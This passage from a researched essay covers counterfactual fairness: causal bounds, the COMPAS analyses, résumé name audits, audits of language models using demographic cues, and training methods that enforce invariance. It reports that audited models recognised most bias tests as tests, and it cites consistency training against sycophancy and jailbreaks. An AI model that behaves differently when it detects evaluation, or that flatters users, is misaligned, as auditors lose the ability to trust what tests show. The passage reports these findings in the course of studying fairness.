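- Switching model: Y = 1 exactly when A and U differ

| Coin U | Constant model, A = 0 | Constant model, A = 1 | Switching model, A = 0 | Switching model, A = 1 |
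|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column contains one 0 and one 1, so in both models

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(A=0)) = P(Y=1 \mid do(A=1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Records of past decisions would therefore look the same under both models, and so would the results of an experiment that assigned people to groups at random. But changing A changes nobody's outcome in the constant model and everybody's in the switching model.

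Both models satisfy a rule that compares groups, so this problem doesn't affect it. It does affect a rule about individuals, because everyone's treatment complies with that rule in one model and breaks it in the other. The data would also look the same if one equation held for some people and the other held for the rest, so the share of people whose outcome depends on their group could be anything from 0% to 100%.

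Equal rates of one half are the worst case. Let p₀ and p₁ be the invitation rates when an experiment sets A to 0 and to 1. Then

$$|p_0 - p_1| \;\leq\; \text{share affected} \;\leq\; \min(p_0 + p_1,\; 2 - p_0 - p_1)$$

If the rates in the two groups are 60% and 20%, group matters for between 40% and 80% of people. If both rates are 97%, it matters for at most 6%. An experiment can prove that someone broke a rule about individuals, but it can rarely prove that nobody did. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves a single formula for ranges of this kind, for variables with any number of values. The ranges are sharp, meaning the same data can't narrow them without further assumptions.

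The example is not unusual. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) restates a theorem that the models in which observations and experiments determine every counterfactual have "measure zero", meaning they are vanishingly rare among all possible models.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

One remedy is to assume *monotonicity*, which here means that belonging to group 1 never helps anyone. This excludes the switching model, in which belonging to group 1 helps everyone whose coin shows 0. The share of people affected by group is then exactly p₀ − p₁, so if the rates are equal, group affects nobody's decision.

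Silva defends counterfactual fairness in the case of a disabled applicant by assuming monotonicity, which here means that the disability never raises anyone's grades. Suppose two applicants have the same grades, but only one has the disability. The disabled applicant would have done at least as well without it, and the other applicant at most as well with it. A predictor that gives credit for a person's grades both with and without the disability will therefore rank the disabled applicant at least as high, even if nobody knows exactly how much the disability lowered their grades. Monotonicity is a claim about individuals, though, so an experiment can refute it, if the group with the disability does better on average, but can't confirm it.

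Another common assumption is *rank preservation*, that everyone would have held the same rank in the other group. The invented screener's equation for marks implies this. The rival equation considered earlier reverses the ranks in group 1 but fits the data equally well.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, points out that anyone who models an outcome as an average plus noise is assuming rank preservation, perhaps without noticing. De Lara wants analysts to choose the assumption about individuals openly, and separately from the parts of the model that data can test. Using averages instead wouldn't always help, since De Lara says French law recognises fairness only at the level of the individual.

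The best remedy is to measure more. If we could see the coins, we could run the experiment only on people with U = 1. In the constant model all of them get invitations, and in the switching model only those assigned to group 0 do. Recording part of the background also helps, because we can then calculate a separate range for each kind of person. With people, though, much of U remains unobserved.

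### Why nested counterfactuals are harder

Path-specific rules rely on nested counterfactuals, which are even harder to estimate. Suppose a college has two departments and rejects everyone in group 0. It would admit each member of group 1 to one department but not the other. Applicants choose a department by tossing a coin, and would have tossed a different coin if they had been in the other group. Half of group 1 gets in, whether they choose their department or the college assigns it.

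The nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)) is whether a person would get in as a member of group 1 who applied to the department they would have chosen in group 0. Half would get in if that choice is unrelated to which department would accept them, and everyone would if the two always match. An experiment that assigns people to groups and departments at random gives the same results in both cases, because it never reveals both a person's choice in group 0 and their acceptance in group 1. Analysts usually assume that the two are unrelated after accounting for recorded factors, and no experiment of this sort can check that assumption.

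Testers can get around this problem when the category reaches the decision-maker through something they can edit. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of software that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises red cars, but colour might also affect how fast a car goes, because other drivers react to it. So the auditors take footage of a blue car and recolour the car red. The footage now shows a red car going at the speed it went as a blue one, which is the combination that the nested counterfactual describes. The college's testers could likewise change the group on a form that already names a department. This method works only if the edited item carries all the information about the category that the decision uses directly.

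Raghavan and Bareinboim also simulated a college with one model for admissions and another for scholarships. The college didn't want race to decide whether an admitted candidate was refused aid. When it trained the models on invented CVs and gave both models the same name for each candidate, nearly half of 1,000 simulated systems missed the target by more than five percentage points. When it could give each model a different name for the same candidate, the systems nearly always met the target.

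### Ranges in place of single values

Testers who have only records can still calculate a range for a counterfactual fairness measure. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* gives a method that works when every recorded variable has a limited number of values. Whatever the hidden factors are, a limited number of hidden types is enough to reproduce the data and the fairness measure (17 for four yes-or-no variables). The method draws thousands of models that fit the records, calculates the measure in each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

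The paper applies this to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. African American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. In the paper's analysis, the direct and indirect effects of race are exactly zero. The spurious effect, which comes from common causes of race and the score, is between 23.5 and 27.7 points. By this analysis, COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race.

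The zeros arise because the causal diagram has no path from race to the score. A search algorithm produced that diagram from the records and some assumptions about which variables come first. Without such a path, the spurious effect equals the observed gap, so the narrow range adds no information about individuals. Nabi and Shpitser, by contrast, assumed in their work on Florida defendants that race affects prior convictions. The paper that reports the zeros warns that another search algorithm could produce a different diagram. It also argues that the spurious gap is unfair anyway, because a program might infer where defendants live and penalise them for it.

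The diagram does contain paths from age and sex to the score, but the ranges for their effects are wide. Being over 30 instead of under 30 directly changes the chance of a high score by between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points. Being male instead of female indirectly changes it by between −5.8 and +17.4 percentage points. These ranges can't show whether COMPAS broke a rule. They also leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models, any of which could be the true one.

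### When the causal diagram is uncertain

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) note in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different diagrams. They resample the data many times, run a search algorithm on each sample and collect the resulting diagrams rather than choosing one. They then fit equations to each diagram, count how often changing the category would change the decision, and report an average with a margin of error.

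In a test on invented data, 100 resamples produced 327 candidate diagrams. When Valério and colleagues specified that the category comes before the other two variables, the number fell to 109, and the average variance of one classifier's counterfactual scores fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Forbidding any arrow from the category to one of those variables lowered the variance further, to 0.0001, but also lowered the estimated rate of changed decisions. A small margin of error therefore shows that the diagrams agree, but they may agree because someone wrongly ruled out an arrow. The margin also leaves out the uncertainty in the two-model example, because each diagram gets only one set of equations for individuals.

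Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, object to averaging over models, because a prediction based on the average may be unfair in every one of them. They also show that exact fairness in every possible model is too much to ask, since only a predictor that gives everyone the same score would pass. Their compromise is to list several plausible models and require approximate fairness in each:

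$$P\left(|f_{a} - f_{a'}| \leq \varepsilon \;\middle|\; x, a\right) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The subscript on f gives a value of the category, and f is the prediction for this person with that value and all its consequences. Changing the category must move the prediction by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose that, in the invented screener, six of the ten points that group 1 lost before applying were due to neighbourhood. One analyst thinks neighbourhood is an effect of group, so group accounts for all ten points. A second thinks neighbourhood is a separate cause that is correlated with group, so group accounts for only four. The score Q + 10A is exactly fair if the first analyst is right, and Q + 4A is exactly fair if the second is. The score Q + 7A is off by three points in either case, so it passes if ε is 3.

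However, two scores can be within the tolerance and still lead to different decisions. The applicant from group 1 with a mark of 55 now scores 62 and gets an invitation. If being in group 1 lowers the mark by only four points, the same person would have scored 59 in group 0 and been turned down.

Russell and colleagues tested their method on the law school records and on COMPAS, using two causal models for each. On COMPAS, the predictor was clearly more accurate than a constant prediction even under strict settings, and its accuracy approached that of an unconstrained predictor as ε grew. The method protects people only if one of the listed models is close to the truth.

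### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that we can do without uncertain causal models because counterfactual fairness amounts to equal rates across groups. They offer a theorem for each direction of this equivalence.

The theorem that counterfactual fairness implies parity holds if the background factors are independent of the category. Counterfactual fairness means each person's prediction would have been the same in the other group, and independence means both groups have the same mix of background factors, so their rates must match. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for Berkeley, assuming that sex and admission have no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, the university's overall admission gap violates counterfactual fairness,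 even though the gap vanished within departments. Without independence, the theorem can fail. The COMPAS diagram above has common causes but no path from race to the score, so it satisfies counterfactual fairness despite a 25-point gap.

For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor with equal rates and treat its output as an estimate of a background factor. They then define a new predictor that outputs that factor. Changing the category while holding the factor fixed leaves the prediction unchanged, so they conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

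By this method we could declare the switching model fair, although a change of group would have reversed every one of its decisions. The decisions have equal rates across groups, so we could label each one a background factor. Silva makes the same objection, that labelling a calculated number a cause doesn't make it a real one. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they start with only a predictor and "can build a causal model of our choice". Their theorem therefore shows only that the predictor is fair in some possible model, which may not be the true one.

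Silva also gives a counterexample. Let X be a test mark with a normal distribution in each group, and let the predictor measure how far each person is from their own group's average:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

Here μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Let ρ be the correlation between the marks a person would have had in each group. For someone with a prediction of z, the prediction in the other group would have had a mean of ρz and a variance of 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average in one group would, on average, have been one above average in the other. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Nobody can learn ρ from data, because each person has a mark in only one group.

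If ρ is 1, people keep their ranks. Rosenblatt and Witter tested a simple method that standardises scores within each group in much the same way, and found that it beat three methods based on counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva disputes the comparison, partly because one of the three methods used every feature except the protected ones, an approach Kusner and colleagues had never proposed. The simple method may still be a sensible choice, but it is counterfactually fair only if people would have kept their ranks, which is an unstated assumption about individuals. Even with that assumption, parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness, since a screener that ranks one group in reverse order can also satisfy parity.

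### When the decision-maker is a program

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no experiment can sample the same person's outcome under both values of a cause. The proof assumes that a person can go through each process only once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it, and even an antidote may leave the body changed. But scoring an application doesn't change a program that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

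The owner of such a program can run it with A = 0 and again with A = 1, keeping every other input and the random seed, which corresponds to the coin U, the same. The two decisions would match under the constant model and be opposite under the switching model. One pair of runs is therefore enough to show which model holds for that person, which nobody could learn without access to the program.

Outsiders who see only one decision per applicant can't estimate the counterfactuals any better for an AI than for a human employer. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) notes that analysts of artificial systems often have a simulator, but that without one they must rely on what they know about similar systems. A tester who can run the system repeatedly but can't fix its random seed can estimate the chance of an invitation under each name. That is enough for a rule about chances,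 but it doesn't show whether one particular rejection would have been an invitation under the other name.

The remaining uncertainty is about the mark an applicant would have had if they had grown up in the other group. We can't observe that mark, but we can run the program to find out how precisely we need to know it. The original screener invites anyone with a group 0 name and a mark of at least 60. Its decision on the group 1 applicant with a mark of 55 therefore breaks counterfactual fairness if they would have had at least five more marks in group 0, and we don't need to know the exact difference. The applicant with a mark of 62, whom the screener rejected because of the name penalty, already has enough marks. If we assume only that belonging to group 1 never raises anyone's mark, that rejection broke the rule.

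## Whether different tests of the same prohibition agree: audits of employers and language models

Anyone who can run a hiring program can give it two versions of an application that differ in the applicant's apparent race and compare the decisions. They must first choose how to signal race. They could change the name, state the applicant's race, rewrite the cover letter in a dialect or list membership of a club. If "race must not influence the decision" has a single meaning, these tests should produce roughly the same result.

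### Names on résumés

Most of the evidence about employers comes from studies that change applicants' names. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) took names from Massachusetts birth records and tested each one on 30 people in Chicago. They preferred names to memberships of minority organisations because they thought memberships were especially likely to convey more than race.

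The researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They sent most employers four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé, chosen at random, had a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white-sounding names led to a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. A white-sounding name thus raised callbacks by 50%, about as much as eight extra years of experience would. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones.

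Callback rates for individual names varied widely around the averages. Emily got callbacks 7.9% of the time and Kristen 13.1%, while Aisha got them 2.2% of the time and Ebony 9.6%. An audit that compared only Emily with Ebony would have found a small advantage for the Black-sounding name. Chance explains some of this variation, since each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. The Black women's names were the only group in which the variation was too large to attribute to chance.

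Names also convey social class. In Massachusetts, 92% of white girls with names from the experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 84% of all white girls. For Black girls the figures were 61% and 70%, so the women's names exaggerated the difference in class between the two groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether class explained their result by comparing names within each race and sex. If it did, names with better-educated mothers should have got more callbacks, but the correlation was negative in all four groups. Among Black men, for example, Rasheed ranked among the highest for mothers' education but got the fewest callbacks.

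This is some evidence against the class explanation. But the check used at most nine names per group, and mothers' education is only a rough guide to what employers infer from a name.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger experiment, which sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap in the same direction. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. This gap is proportionally far smaller than the earlier one, perhaps because very large employers are less biased. The companies also differed widely, and the 20% that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. Men and women got responses at the same average rate, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

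Two audits that use different cues may therefore disagree just because they tested different employers. To compare cues fairly, researchers have to try them all on the same decision-maker. Few employers would read thousands of versions of one application without noticing the repetition, but researchers can test a language model this way.

### Language models favour different groups in different audits

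Early audits of language models reached different results. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked a model to make 70 kinds of decision about people, either stating each person's demographics or implying them with a name, and found that it favoured women and minorities. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, though the models responded more favourably when the prompt stated a person's race. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists other studies in which models judged applications one at a time, as in Tamkin and colleagues' audit, but penalised minorities. It also cites a study in which the same groups did well when a model chose between candidates and badly when it set salaries.

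Which group is favoured also depends on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the method of Kline and colleagues to 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, and tested each on 24,024 pairs of résumés. Only one model favoured white-sounding names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women's names.

In one of the most careful recent audits, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. The requests presented job applications, credit files and emergency patients in versions that differed only in the person's name. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black-sounding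 names got ratings about 0.05 points higher, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

These results rule out large gaps better than small ones. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the medical rankings, their method measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. In the same rankings, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference.

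The models also tended to recognise an obvious test. Every model ranked four applications as equal when they differed only in names that suggested different races, and also when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, even in the hobby version. Because an audit of this kind can't reveal a preference, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the contrast between names among applications of varying quality. The models then mentioned fairness only 2% of the time.

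Their prompts were short, and most runs switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A longer prompt may change the result. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

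### Several cues for one category

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four demographic cues within the same models. They used questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. They conveyed race with a note giving the user's first name, a note stating the user's race, a past conversation with a real Black or white user, or a translation of the question into African American English. In all, they ran 14.8 million prompts on GPT-5.2 and two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B.

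Three models and three kinds of advice gave nine combinations. In eight of them, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about which race got the more favourable answers, and the result for sex was the same. If we take the majority result as correct, an audit using a single cue would have been wrong about which group was favoured 32% of the time for race and 23% for sex. Results from dialect and past conversations differed from the majority most often, and results from names rarely did.

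These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is. The researchers used seven sources of racial cues, including three lists of names, which gives 21 pairs to compare in each combination. One clear reversal among 21 isn't surprising. A cue also counts towards the 32% even if the gap it produces is tiny, and names and past conversations usually produced almost no gap between Black and white users. Unlike the other cues, dialect had no white counterpart, so the researchers compared it with the original question in standard English, which contained no cue.

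The cues did have large effects of their own. In a smaller set of repeated runs, GPT-5.2's average salary recommendation ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600 across eight versions of the same questions, one of which had no cue. Repeating a version changed its average far less, with a standard deviation of at most $676.

Most of this probably has little to do with race. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed a model's answers compared with giving no cue. The changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and white users with the same type of cue, but only 0.66 between users of the same race with different types. Adding any name or any past conversation seems to change the advice, whichever race it suggests.

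Many of the cues also barely conveyed race to the models. The researchers asked each model to classify the users in the Black versions as Black, white or unknown.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B: classified as Black | GPT-5.2: classified as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7% to 11.2%, depending on the list | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
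| Past conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

OLMo2 classified 65% of users as Black when the prompt said they were, and almost none otherwise. A name test may therefore find no gap only because the model didn't connect the names with race. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure whether their models made that connection, so their result has the same weakness. Asking a model about a user's race is an imperfect check, because its answer may not reflect what affects its salary advice.

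Names can convey race much better when combined with other cues. Keita and colleagues combined names with affiliations and, for some groups, a language. Four models identified the Black versions of the résumés as Black almost every time. For the white versions, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell, and they answered "white" only 8% of the time. A comparison between "Black" and "white" applicants may therefore be one between applicants whose race the models can identify and applicants whose race they usually can't.

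Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested six cues on seven models, with over ten million responses. The average answers for a given group were strongly correlated across cues, but the gaps between groups varied enough to change conclusions about bias. In one example, Gemma 3 answered yes to a health question when it knew nothing about the user. It answered no to both men and women when a note stated the user's gender, and yes to both when it was given a real past conversation. Only the test with a note of the user's name showed a difference, with the model answering yes to a man and no to a woman.

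Weeber and colleagues found that the most explicit cues tended to produce the largest gaps, while Hofmann and colleagues found that models treated people better when a prompt stated their race. These findings can both be true because a stated race is a stronger signal than a name, so it can have a larger effect in either direction.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tried to vary only how openly a prompt conveyed identity. They gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each about a person. The prompt either stated the person's race and gender or left the model to work them out from a logic puzzle. They compared each decision with the one the model made without any demographic information. With the puzzle, models were 4.4 percentage points more likely to switch to the option that was worse for the person. Switches to the better option rose by only 0.9 points. The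 models solved nearly all the puzzles, so misidentifying the person can't explain the change.

However, the decisions became less favourable to every racial group, including white people. On average, the rate of favourable switches minus the rate of unfavourable ones fell from +2.8 to −0.1 points for white people and from +1.9 to −1.4 for Black people, so the gap between them grew only from 0.9 to 1.3 points. The gap between white and Hispanic people grew more, from 2.9 to 5.0. Based on a control experiment, Shafiei and colleagues attributed most of the overall shift in the smaller models to the extra reasoning that the puzzle required, and the shift in the leading models to the missing label. The study is good evidence that decisions depend on how a prompt conveys identity, but weaker evidence that hidden cues increase discrimination between groups.

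### Why cues disagree

Tests that use different cues for the same category can give different results for at least three reasons. People may mean different things by the category, and each cue may change a different part of what they mean. A cue may also convey other information, such as social class. Or the model may treat the cues inconsistently, for example because its developers trained it to be fair when a prompt mentions race but not when a prompt only implies it. On the causal abstraction account, all three would show up as failures of causal consistency.

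An audit that varies two cues separately can narrow this down. Suppose an applicant with a mark of 62 submits an application that states their group and includes a cover letter, written in either standard English or a dialect common in group 1. Here are the scores from three invented screeners that each take off five points for a different reason.

| Reason for the deduction | Group 0, standard English | Group 0, dialect | Group 1, standard English | Group 1, dialect |
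|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated membership of group 1 | 62 | 62 | 57 | 57 |
| Dialect | 62 | 57 | 62 | 57 |
| Dialect together with stated membership of group 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 57 |

An audit that changes both cues at once compares the first and last scores in each row, and finds a five-point gap for all three screeners. The screeners differ in their two middle scores.

Keita and colleagues ran a similar experiment on sex. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, which differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries that were 1% to 2.8% higher on average for the male versions. This result held whether the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary or senior recruiter, and across 48 ways of analysing the data. Differences between races were less consistent.

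They then varied the two kinds of cue separately on 300 résumés, using four models in both roles. The male descriptions raised the estimate for every model in both roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the ordinary role, but for only one in the senior role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Someone who had seen only the first experiment might have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's sex. Whether the rest of the gap is sex discrimination depends on whether an employer may pay more for someone whose résumé describes them as "decisive".

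If a screener penalises a dialect, a tester can investigate why by adding a third cover letter in informal English that is equally common in both groups. If that letter also loses five points, the screener is probably penalising informality rather than anything specific to the group. If only the dialect of group 1 loses points, the screener is reacting to something more closely connected with the group, even though it ignores the group when the form states it. For names, the tester could add the parents' occupations to every application. If the gap between Greg and Jamal then shrinks, the names had probably been conveying class.

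Tonneau and colleagues tried to separate such influences statistically. A prompt's reading level helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the race the model inferred helped in seven. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,200 more when it classified the user as Black rather than white, while the race the cue was supposed to convey made no clear difference. But reading level varied along with the type of cue, so an experiment that changed one without the other would be more convincing. OLMo2 is a clearer case. It never classified a user as Black because of dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. It seems to have responded to the wording without making any racial inference that the researchers could measure.

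These experiments can't settle whether a dialect is part of race. A rule that covers only stated race would permit the second screener in the table, while one that also covers dialects common in a racial group would forbid it. A rule that covers only names omits even more. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' demographics to nine open models after researchers had removed identifying details.

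If a Black-sounding name raises a model's salary advice and African American English lowers it, it is hard to say whether the model is biased for or against Black people, but both changes break a rule that neither cue may affect the advice. The rule must allow for small differences, since almost any edit can move a language model's answer a little. A tester can set this margin by changing a hobby, or replacing one white-sounding name with another, and measuring how much the answers move.

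The tester also has to give both groups the same applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for part of their hiring test, Black-sounding names appeared to lose 0.32 rating points, but this was because the two groups had received different applications. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

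## Writing and enforcing the restriction inside an AI system

An auditor can change what an employer reads but not what the employer then thinks. The owner of a hiring program can change the application the program reads and also overwrite the numbers it computes before scoring that application. Greiner and Rubin defined the effect of race through the employer's perception of it, which no experimenter can set directly. If a program computes something like a perception, its owner can set it by overwriting the relevant numbers.

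A rule against the influence of group membership can therefore take four forms. The builders can withhold the feature from the program, require equal outputs on paired inputs, require equal outputs for a simulated person whose whole history differs, or hold the program's internal representation of the feature constant.

To compare them, suppose the invented screener reads both the applicant's name and college, each of which reveals the applicant's group. The program first sets an internal flag G to 1 if either cue indicates group 1. It then computes the score Q − 5G, where Q is the applicant's mark, and invites anyone who scores at least 60. Our two applicants from group 1, with marks of 62 and 55, score 57 and 50.

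| Restriction | Intervention | First applicant (57 now) | Second applicant (50 now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the name | Delete N from every application | 57, no invitation | 50, no invitation |
| Equal outputs on paired inputs | Set N = 0 and keep the college and mark | 57, no invitation | 50, no invitation |
| Equal outputs for a simulated person | Set A = 0 and recalculate the name, college and mark | 72, invitation | 65, invitation |
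| Fix the internal representation | Set G = 0 for everyone | 62, invitation | 55, no invitation |

Deleting or changing the name alone makes no difference, because the college still triggers the flag. Fixing the flag removes the penalty whichever cue triggered it, but only the simulated person regains the ten points lost before applying.

### Withholding the feature

A program can't use a field it never receives, so withholding a field guarantees, without testing, that it has no influence. The guarantee doesn't cover proxies for that field. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 nameless versions representing four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore. Models could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender.

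Removing explicit references to a trait also leaves correlated wording in place. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. Even after the researchers removed identifying details and replaced gendered words, gender was still easy to infer from a small set of ordinary word choices, often between terms with similar meanings. Ethnicity was much harder to infer.

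These results don't prove that anonymous résumés lead to biased decisions, because a screener may ignore a clue that a classifier could exploit. But they make it risky to assume that deleting names is enough, and deleting every correlated word would remove most of the résumé.

### Equal outputs on paired inputs

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the requirement of equal outputs a general definition. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z. A predictor f has *counterfactual invariance* to Z if

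$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values z and z′, with exceptions of probability zero. What this blocks depends on how someone produces X(z′). If a tester replaces only the name, the rule blocks the influence of the name and lets through every cue that stayed the same. If the tester rewrites everything that group would have changed, the rule becomes counterfactual fairness.

*Consistency training* teaches a language model to meet such a requirement. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions on prompts that differed in whether the user endorsed a wrong answer. The first version records the model's own answer y to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give that answer to the prompt with the added cue, by minimising

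$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{cue}})$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The second version trains the model's internal states on the two prompts to match, wherever the prompts end in the same words.

Both versions made models agree less often with users' wrong answers, by similar amounts, and neither reduced accuracy much on general-knowledge questions. In one model, training the internal states to match barely reduced the output-matching loss, and training the outputs to match pushed the internal states for the two prompts further apart, so equal outputs don't imply equal internal states.

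The method needs a clean prompt that the model already responds to well. With race, it may be unclear which prompt is the clean one. If we train the screener to treat group 1 names like group 0 names, the first applicant scores 62. If we train it the other way round, everyone with a mark of 62 scores 57. Both programs satisfy the paired rule, which requires equal scores but doesn't specify what the score should be. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) also cites evidence that consistency training can worsen faults a model already has.

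In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing a clean prompt by writing roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They started from a small model they had fine-tuned on conversations without people in them. Ordinary training for helpfulness then made the model treat the groups less equally. One cause was that the *reward model*, the program that grades answers during this training, gave identical answers higher grades when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

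The best method tested swaps the demographic words in an answer. For example, it takes an answer written for a man, changes the words to refer to a woman, and checks whether it earns the same grade as answers written for women. This method produced the most even treatment in open-ended answers. A simpler method, which made the model's next-word probabilities match across the two versions, did well on yes-or-no questions but still let the model insert irrelevant remarks about race or gender in longer answers. All the methods slowed the growth of bias, but none kept it as low as it had been at the start.

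Even a carefully matched pair of inputs differs in more than the category. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that a model changed 14.9% of its answers, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They also reanalysed an earlier study of medical decisions and found that only 5 of 120 tests showed more sensitivity to the intended change than to paraphrasing.

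Similar rates don't prove that gender has no influence, because paraphrases may change answers at random while gender pushes them in one direction. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the direction of the changes, and they found a clear gender bias on a task of guessing occupations from biographies.

The question format can also mislead. *Beyond the Name* (2026) made 41,717 paired comparisons and found that when a model was forced to choose between two résumés, it appeared to select one group at only 0.39 times the rate of the other. The format and the order of the options caused this gap. *Position* (2026) recommends controlling the randomness in a model's answers so that chance differences aren't mistaken for effects of group membership.

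### Training without pairs

Writing a convincing counterpart for a long text is difficult, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what pattern an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label the predictor learns from, or the label causes the text.

Suppose a screener learns from recruiters' past decisions. The recruiters read the applications first, so the text caused the label. An invariant predictor uses only the parts of an application that group doesn't affect. If those parts have no other connection with group, its scores must have the same distribution in both groups:

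$$f(X) \perp A$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The scores need not match among the people the recruiters hired. If recruiters penalised group 1, its members needed better applications to get hired, so a fair predictor should give higher scores to those who were hired.

Now suppose the screener learns to predict skill, and skilled people write better applications. The label here causes the text. If skill is more common in one group because of some shared cause, such as region, an invariant predictor's scores will differ between the groups overall. They must match only among people with the same skill Y:

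$$f(X) \perp A \mid Y$$

The first condition is demographic parity and the second is equalized odds. They usually conflict, so a builder who enforces the wrong one may lose useful information about skill without achieving invariance. If the firm kept only some of its records, equalized odds can apply even when the text caused the label.

Both conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because a system can meet them across groups without being invariant in each case. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as an unavoidable limit of observational data.

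### Equal outputs for a simulated person

This form of the restriction is counterfactual fairness. It blocks influence through names, colleges and marks only as far as the simulation includes them, so any influence the simulation leaves out can still affect the decision.

We have the equations for the invented screener, but not for real records. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* prompts a language model to change the protected entry in a record and then any other feature that the change would plausibly affect. It gives the model no causal rules, so the result depends on the model's own estimates of how society works. If the model estimated that belonging to group 1 lowers the mark by four points instead of ten, the second applicant's simulated mark would be 59, and a screener without a name penalty would pass the test for this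 person, although it would fail with the correct ten points.

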